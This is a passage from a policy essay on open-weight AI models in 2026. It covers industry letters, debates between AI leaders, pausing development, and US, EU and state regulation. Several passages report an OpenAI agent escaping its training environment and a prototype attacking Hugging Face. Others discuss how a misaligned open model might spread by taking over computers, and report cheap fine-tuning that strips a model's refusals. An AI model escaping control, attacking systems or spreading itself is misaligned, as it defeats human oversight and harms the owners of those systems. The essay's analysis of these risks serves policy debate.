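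Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 supports the point about defenders, and researchers have found hidden faults in open models. The argument is weaker on what happens after someone finds a fault. The signatories compare open models to open-source software, where a programmer can fix a bug and most users will install the fix because they want the software to work. But someone who misuses a model wants to keep the fault, and nobody can make them install a corrected version.

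### Who signed it and what they sell

Reports differ on who signed the letter because the list kept growing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, counted about 25 signatories on the first day, not including OpenAI or Anthropic. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) reported that OpenAI had signed but Google had not. Google had signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft put the total at more than 270 on 3 August. Its list now includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta, but not Anthropic.

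Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that China's progress was "not an argument against openness", but showed the need for a national framework to test new models and manage their risks. OpenAI could sign the letter without changing that position, because the letter favours testing and doesn't require anyone to publish a model.

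Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights:

| Company | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open models strengthen safety, and the world needs closed ones too | Sells the chips that both kinds of model run on |
| Microsoft | Organised and published the letter | Sells computing power and software that can use many developers' models |
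| Meta | Signed, and promoted "personal superintelligence" for everyone | Earns most of its money from advertising |
| OpenAI | Signed late, and wants a national framework | Sells access to closed models |
| Anthropic | Didn't sign, opposes a ban and wants mandatory testing | Sells access to closed models |

Nvidia also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, with more than 25 other companies, to promote open models as a means of defence. If open models become popular, Nvidia sells more chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic may have to cut their prices just as both prepare to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which side is right.

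Wide access also doesn't require open weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented personal superintelligence as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments, but a company could give everyone such an assistant and still run all of them on its own servers. A year earlier, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) had criticised both OpenAI and Meta for moving towards closed models and warned of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use.

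### Anthropic's answer

On 27 July Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this danger is the same whether or not the model is open, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for China's army and security services. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He considers open models potentially riskier here, since nobody can withdraw them. But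 banning American businesses from using them would achieve little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

Amodei therefore proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping companies from industrial-scale distillation (training their models on answers from rivals' models), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

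He accepted many of the letter's points about access and competition, but not that open models necessarily favour defenders. His counterexample was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He wanted such questions tested before release.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that he opposed a ban even though it would shield American AI companies from competition. This answers part of the accusation, but the measures he does support would still slow down the Chinese companies that undercut Anthropic's prices. He could support these measures sincerely, though, for the reasons he gave.

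If a closed model failed Amodei's test, its developer could add monitoring and try again, but users of an open model could remove whatever the developer added. A rule that treats both kinds alike could therefore, in practice, keep the most capable open models from being released. Amodei thinks better safeguards may be possible, and points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules. His claim that testing differs from a ban depends a good deal on whether such methods work.

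### Ball and Altman

Dean Ball, who helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, told Axios in June that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, he posted six observations about it on X. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* reproduces them in full.

Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development by discouraging investment. He added that a world dominated by them would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure, a future he called a "dystopian hellscape".

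The post sounds more hostile to open models than Ball is. In 2024 he had argued that America would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI, and in the July post he thought models as capable as K3 made the world only a little more dangerous. He also predicted that the government would discourage the use of Chinese models by creating legal uncertainty. Sacks took this as a plan to protect OpenAI, but Mowshowitz points out that Ball was making a prediction and did not favour a ban. Ball later added that openly releasing frontier models was close to becoming too dangerous, unless there was a major technical advance in safety.

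In August, Ball (2026) made a more general argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, an essay on OpenAI's website marked as his own view and not the company's. He calls the concentration of power the largest long-run risk from AI. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, he argues, because they needed soldiers to fight and workers to pay taxes. If machines can do the fighting and data centres can produce the revenue, a government may no longer need its people's consent, even if it still holds elections.

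Ball therefore shares the main fear of those who want open models, but he doubts that open models are the remedy. He thinks power is also badly balanced in a world where any malicious individual can easily harm millions. He would rather have several centres of power that restrain one another.

Altman raised a related worry in an interview that month with the podcaster David Senra. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman feared AI might escape human control, but also that people frightened by this might hand control to a few companies. Altman described them as thinking, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei.

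Altman has a point, since governments sometimes keep powers they took in an emergency. But his warning is a weak argument for publishing weights, and his own company keeps its best models closed. Three months later, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. He evidently accepts some limits for safety too, so he and Amodei disagree about which limits are worthwhile.

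### Whether open release speeds up rivals or discourages them

Ball's claim that open models slow AI development rests on how companies pay for that development. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a new model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free rival matches it. If the rival takes eight months, the developer makes a $2 billion profit. If it takes four, the developer loses $2 billion, and investors may refuse to pay for the next model.

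Kristian Stout, who writes about technology policy, considers Ball's position contradictory. In *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), he argues that if customers value the strongest models, they will keep paying for them, and if they don't, there is little reason to regret the lost investment. Both of Ball's claims could still be true, because customers may value a model highly but pay for it only until a free one matches it.

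Stout is more convincing on the alternatives to state funding. Companies often pay for technology they give away because it helps them sell something else. Linux, for example, became the basis of Google's Android and much of cloud computing. Nvidia could likewise fund open models to sell chips. Open release hasn't deterred Moonshot's investors either, since Mowshowitz relays a report that the company planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months.

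Ball responds to the Linux comparison by arguing that frontier AI needs far more capital than ordinary software. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China* replies that the internet also required huge investments in cables and data centres. The internet comparison only partly works, because the owner of a cable can charge everyone who uses it, while Moonshot cannot charge people who run K3 on their own machines. Running a model is never free, as Stratechery's *Who’s Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out, but the money can go to a hosting company that did nothing to develop it.

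Open release can also speed up rivals. Other developers can study a published model and build on it, and Mowshowitz believes this has been important in the past. He also recalls that DeepSeek's R1 led American companies to bring forward some of their releases. A strong open model could therefore speed up competition for a few months but reduce the money available for development over several years. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

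Whether an open release spreads or concentrates power probably depends on who publishes the model. When a company behind the frontier gives away a good model, the leaders lose some of their profits. But a release by a leader may make it harder for small companies to raise money, as Altman hoped in his 2022 email, and could leave fewer companies in control of AI.

In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert agrees with Ball's prediction that open models will cut the leading companies' profits and slow the arrival of the most powerful AI. He considers this good for society, because people would have more time to solve the problems that new abilities create, and no single company would have as much power. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could likewise take Ball's objection as an argument for open release.

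### Weights without computing power

Within days of announcing K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies help meet the demand, but only those with large numbers of chips.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that openness alone won't give everyone access to AI, because using an open model also takes computing power, further training of the model, and staff to deploy and oversee it, which few organisations can provide. It proposes publicly supported infrastructure and institutions to go with open models. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) similarly calls for a research centre shared by universities, companies and public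 bodies, and accepts that the centre would need as much computing power as frontier research.

Proposals like these lend some support to Ball's prediction that open AI would depend on public money. He says that when he worked in government, advocates asked him to back a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models with a subsidy and give them away. But funding one data centre wouldn't make the state the only provider of AI. Ball also wrote that every advocate he had met ultimately conceded this outcome, though Stout and Lambert, at least, do not concede it.

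Computing power matters even more for the kind of domination that Ball fears. A government with 100,000 times as many chips as a citizens' group can run about 100,000 times as many copies of the same model. Both have the weights, but the government can watch far more people, write far more propaganda and control far more drones. Open weights could narrow the gap in quality between their models without changing how many copies each can run.

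Public weights would help most against a company that abuses its position. If OpenAI raised its prices or refused to serve a country, customers could switch to an open model, which several hosting companies could compete to run. OpenAI would have to consider that possibility even if few customers left. Its rivals would still depend on chipmakers, including Nvidia, one of the letter's main backers.

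Amodei's fear of authoritarian governments also counts against American companies publishing their best models. If OpenAI published a model better than any that China had, China's army could use it. The US government can restrict exports of chips, but it has no comparable way to control who downloads a file. Forbidding open models would not remove the danger, because Amodei is right that the army could also use a secret one. The objection to publishing hardly applies to gpt-oss, which was well behind OpenAI's best models.

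### Pausing AI once weights are public

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki signed in the same week that OpenAI endorsed open weights.

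The two positions are partly compatible. Governments could stop companies from training stronger models while leaving existing ones in use, whether open or closed. Training frontier models takes enormous data centres, which are easier to find and inspect than copies of a model's weights. But if the danger came from a model that was already public, such a pause would come too late.

A single company can still pause work on its own models. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped its isolated training environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Neither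 company could have stopped outsiders from running or retraining a model it had already published.

A company can also lose its lead during such a pause. If closed models are four months ahead and their developers stop for six, open models could move two months ahead. That assumes open developers keep improving at the same pace, which Mowshowitz doubts. He argues that Chinese companies advance quickly by following American ones, and that they would take a long time to learn to lead even if America stopped completely. Closed developers might therefore be able to pause for more than four months before open models took the lead.

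Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. On 30 November they proposed shared ceilings on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each ceiling. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first ceiling should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

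Open weights make such an agreement harder to enforce, because someone else can train a model past the ceiling after its developer publishes it. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Checking a few dozen data centres would be much less intrusive than checking everyone who might retrain a downloaded model.

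Governments could take a middle course with very large models by acting on the companies that host them. Stout argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Most people who use K3 need a hosting company, so acting on a few hosts could reduce its use considerably. This would not stop a criminal group or a state with its own servers, and it would become less effective as hardware improved.

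Lambert, a leading supporter of open models, doubts that strict rules would do more than delay them, because he thinks open models will eventually pass every important threshold. He still wants the strongest closed models to stay several months ahead to give people time to prepare. He also thinks it would be seriously risky to publish the weights of a model that was alone at the frontier, a view close to Amodei's.

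### A misaligned model that anyone can run

*It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, an online post, argues that forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop, should account for open models. It calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and doesn't support regulating open AI today, but it urges work on the risks before they become extreme.

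OpenAI could shut down the prototype that attacked Hugging Face because the company controlled every copy. If the weights had been public, each person running the model would have had to switch off their own copy. Most would probably do so after a serious incident, but some might not hear about it, might not believe it, or might find the model too useful to give up.

Public weights would also make it easier for a misaligned model to spread on its own. A closed model would have to get its weights, a very large file, past its developer's security, whereas an open model's weights are already on public websites, so an AI agent would only need computers to run them on. Kimi K3.1 Pro has broken into simulated company networks, which makes it plausible that an agent could take over some machines, though a model of that size needs far more hardware than most hijacked computers have. No open model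 is known to have spread this way.

The letter's signatories would answer that relying on a few closed models is also risky. If one company's model runs much of the economy and has a hidden fault, the fault affects everyone at once. If there are many models, people have others to fall back on, and some may help detect or contain the one that fails.

Whether having many different models makes a society safer depends on how many have to fail to cause a disaster. Suppose there are 20 models, each with an independent 2% chance of a dangerous fault. The chance that all 20 have one is practically zero, but the chance that at least one does is about 33%. Variety therefore makes a society safer if it can cope with one dangerous model as long as it has sound ones, but each additional model increases the danger if one dangerous model is enough to start a pandemic.

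Real models are also less independent than the ones in this example. One user quoted by Mowshowitz found that K3 claimed to be Claude, Anthropic's model, about one time in ten. If models are trained on one another's answers, they may pick up the same faults. Twenty open models could then offer much less protection than twenty independent ones.

Further tests could reduce some of this uncertainty. Lambert believed the harm would have been relatively minor even if Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts that spring, had been published in July. Mowshowitz thought Mythos was in a different class from K3, and gave about a 10% chance that people would regret K3's release and a 2% chance that it was a serious mistake. He expected an open model to reach Mythos's level by the end of 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 at hacking AISI's simulated networks in November,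 so evidence about how much harm such a model causes may come fairly soon.

### Liberty, safety and permanent mistakes

Two people could agree on all those probabilities and still disagree about publishing a model. Suppose both believe that a release would raise the chance of a catastrophic attack by one percentage point and lower the chance of a lasting dictatorship by the same amount. If only one of them considers the dictatorship worse than the attack, only that person would favor publishing, and laboratory tests could not settle their disagreement.

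The fact that a release can't be undone is a good argument for waiting only if waiting is harmless. A government or company that gained overwhelming power from AI might also be impossible to remove, and Amodei himself fears that an authoritarian state could become permanently superior. If waiting made this more likely, then waiting to avoid one irreversible mistake could cause another. A single release by one company probably has little effect on the balance of power, so the case for waiting is stronger there than for a law that would keep all frontier models closed indefinitely.

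In his principles for his team, Ball says he wants people to keep their autonomy in using AI, even if that means somewhat less security and economic growth. He also accepts that a small class of serious risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow as possible. Stout and Amodei could probably both accept these principles, but they would still disagree about whether a frontier model that anyone can download poses one of those risks.

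## How governments treat open-weight models

Safety rules usually apply to a company that can see how people use its product and can withdraw it if something goes wrong, as the developer of a closed AI model can. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over security concerns, as Forlini recalled in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). A month later Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, published Kimi K3. No government could have withdrawn it in the same way, because even if Moonshot had been willing to obey an American order, it could not have taken back the copies people had downloaded.

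Governments can still make a developer test a model before release. Afterwards they can regulate the companies that host it and the businesses that build on it, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it. But a hosting company sees only its own customers, and a business that buys software with a model inside may not know which model it is.

### Monitoring, then promotion

In 2023 President Biden ordered a review of whether the US government should restrict the publication of model weights. The telecommunications agency NTIA carried out the review and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The report advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available, according to NTIA's fact sheet (2024).

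The NTIA compared open models with the alternatives and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes the agency's explanation that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult". The agency wanted the government to collect better evidence, if necessary by requiring developers to accept audits and disclose information, and to prepare responses for different levels of risk. In its comment to the agency, OpenAI had also asked for models to be tested before release.

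NTIA's advice was reasonable for the models of 2024 but is a poor guide to what the government should do about a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. The agency acknowledged that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future models.

The Trump administration went further and began to promote open models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it left the decision to publish weights with developers, but told federal agencies to make open models easier to build and adopt. It also proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and asked the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The plan set out policies but was not a law, and it did not require developers to test a model before publishing it.

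The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a bill in Congress, would write some of this into law. It would have the Commerce Department identify what keeps people from adopting American open models, assess the risks of leading models from foreign adversaries, and publish a comparison of their cost and performance. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), its sponsor. It would support only models that Americans develop and make available, and would exclude any developed by a Chinese-controlled company. An American company's adaptation of a Chinese model could be hard to classify.

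### The debate over banning Chinese models

After K3 came out, the administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini said the aims were to prevent a crippling cyberattack and preserve America's lead. Industry figures objected, and many of their companies signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models helped keep prices down. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

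Forlini doubted that principle was the companies' main motive. Replit doesn't make its own models, so it benefits from cheap ones, and OpenAI may not want the government to decide which models companies can offer. Researchers have less commercial interest, and much of their work on models' internal activity uses Alibaba's Qwen.

Officials also looked at measures short of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises reporting by Axios, lists limits on government purchasing, cybersecurity warnings and other regulatory pressure. The year before, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which the article says would effectively block American access to their technology without a licence.

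That seems doubtful for weights that are already public, because the Entity List mainly restricts what people may export to a listed company. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is already on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Hugging Face, an American company, still used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on its systems.

So far the US government has mainly restricted its own use of Chinese models. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies. The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to every model from a foreign adversary, but it had not passed when the House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed the department's order.

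In November the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, described this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. There was still no general ban on American companies using Chinese open models.

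As Amodei pointed out, a ban would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It makes more sense as a way to avoid commercial dependence on China or to keep faulty models out of important systems. But limits on particular uses would probably be enough to achieve both aims.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, made proposals better suited to models that nobody can withdraw. It wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and to set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Defenders would quickly learn what a new model can do, and hosts would have a standard to follow.

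### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

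The chairmen found that Chinese models are common in American products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives many of their figures. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the preceding year. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen in customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The food delivery company DoorDash reported more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models.

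The case of the third company, Anysphere, supports the chairmen's point that these models are hard to trace. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Before then, a customer who wanted to avoid Chinese models could have bought Cursor without knowing that it used one.

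The comparison with Huawei is weaker when it comes to how hard the technology is to remove. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models only through American service providers, which keep its data separate.

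Companies could still depend on future versions. The chairmen note that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that built its products on Qwen could keep the version it has, but might have to pay for the next one or go without it.

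On security, the chairmen cite a September finding by an American AI developer that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing most of the Zhipu model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. However, the five-month gap in their example falls within AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months.

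The chairmen also describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacks are more direct evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but it is less clear how much publishing the weights mattered, since people can also use DeepSeek's models through an API.

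The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the main ones:

- build an American open-weight AI initiative
- set a standard for tracing where models come from, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
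- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The ban on federal work would allow narrow waivers. The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing resources and have government agencies use their products, according to a second Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

The chairmen therefore want more open models, provided they are American. The best American open model placed tenth in the independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models, so they would presumably welcome a stronger successor to gpt-oss. Such a model would reduce dependence on China and the risk of hidden faults that serve Beijing. It would not reduce misuse, because criminals could remove its refusals just as cheaply.

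### The European Union's exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, including those that foreign companies offer in the EU. Its rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act normally requires the developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act lifts the first two duties if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about its design and use. Someone who downloads such a model already has much of what the documentation would contain. The copyright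 and training-data duties remain because the weights don't reveal what text the developer used.

The licence has to be open, so the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that forbid commercial use, charge for access or restrict users above a certain size. The Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss qualifies, but Meta's Llama licence would not, because of its limit on users.

The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must meet all four duties. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The preamble to the Act says early notice is especially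 important for open models because making them comply may be harder after release.

Some of the Act's powers do little once the weights are public. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but that would not remove the copies people already have. According to the guidelines, people who modify a model usually take on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Someone who spends $4,400 on removing a large model's refusals would use far less computing than that.

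OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet these duties. The code calls for safeguards that withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning and suit the way the developer releases the model. This standard is demanding for open-weight models because trained refusals don't meet it. However, the code's security requirements stop applying once the developer publishes the weights, since they no longer need protection from theft.

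### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law covers the release of model weights because it defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

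The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also publish a report summarising those assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Both duties suit open-weight models because they apply before or at release. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which is useful whether or not a model is open.

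Incident reporting works less well because the developer can't monitor the copies other people run. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger, but it may learn of an incident from the news, if at all. California also accepts reports from the public, which partly makes up for this. One kind of incident, unauthorised access to weights that leads to death or injury, hardly applies when anyone is allowed to download them.

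New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows the California law, but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have kept some open models from being published. The state later dropped the ban in amendments agreed with the governor.

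Congress may replace such state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on one proposal to do so. In July, two of the draft's backers helped introduce the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance (2026). OpenAI also wants a federal framework, but has warned that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". It argues that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier.

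### If OpenAI published a much stronger model in early 2027

If OpenAI released the weights of a new model in February 2027, free of charge and under the same licence as gpt-oss, its duties would depend largely on how much computing power it had used to train the model.

Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of H100 chip time. Each chip performs at most about 10¹⁵ calculations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, so the total was at most about 7.6 × 10²⁴ calculations, just below the EU's threshold. With ten times as much computing, the new model would probably exceed the EU threshold but not the American ones, and with fifty times as much, it would probably exceed them all. These are rough estimates, because the EU also counts computing used to generate training data.

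For the model trained with fifty times as much computing, OpenAI would have these main duties, assuming Congress had not changed the law:

| Jurisdiction | Assess | Publish | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nothing specific to open weights, though it could submit the model for voluntary review | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| European Union | Systemic risks, with simulated attacks on the model | A summary of the training data | Notice that the model passed the threshold, documents for regulators and businesses that use the model, and serious incidents |
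| California | Catastrophic risks, including those from using the model inside OpenAI | Its safety framework and a report on the model | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, and regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York | Catastrophic risks, much as in California | Its safety framework and a report on the model | Critical incidents within 72 hours |

According to Bot Mutiny, the White House has a seven-page voluntary framework dated 31 July 2026, but the government is withholding it in a lawsuit over public records. This makes it hard to tell what a federal review would involve, and outsiders can't check whether reviewers would treat an open model differently from a closed one.

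None of these laws directly forbids OpenAI from publishing the weights. But California can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow their own safety frameworks. If malicious fine-tuning showed that the new model had High capability in biology, OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework would require sufficient safeguards before release. OpenAI has no safeguards that survive fine-tuning, so publishing the weights anyway could break the law. OpenAI could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

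The EU could be a bigger obstacle, because the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the AI Act, which OpenAI can't rewrite. The Commission would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and could fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The reporting duties also cover different incidents. If a gang used a modified copy to shut down a German hospital and a patient died, OpenAI would probably have to report this to the EU once it learned of the model's role. In California, an attack by people using the model would generally count as a critical incident only if it were part of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
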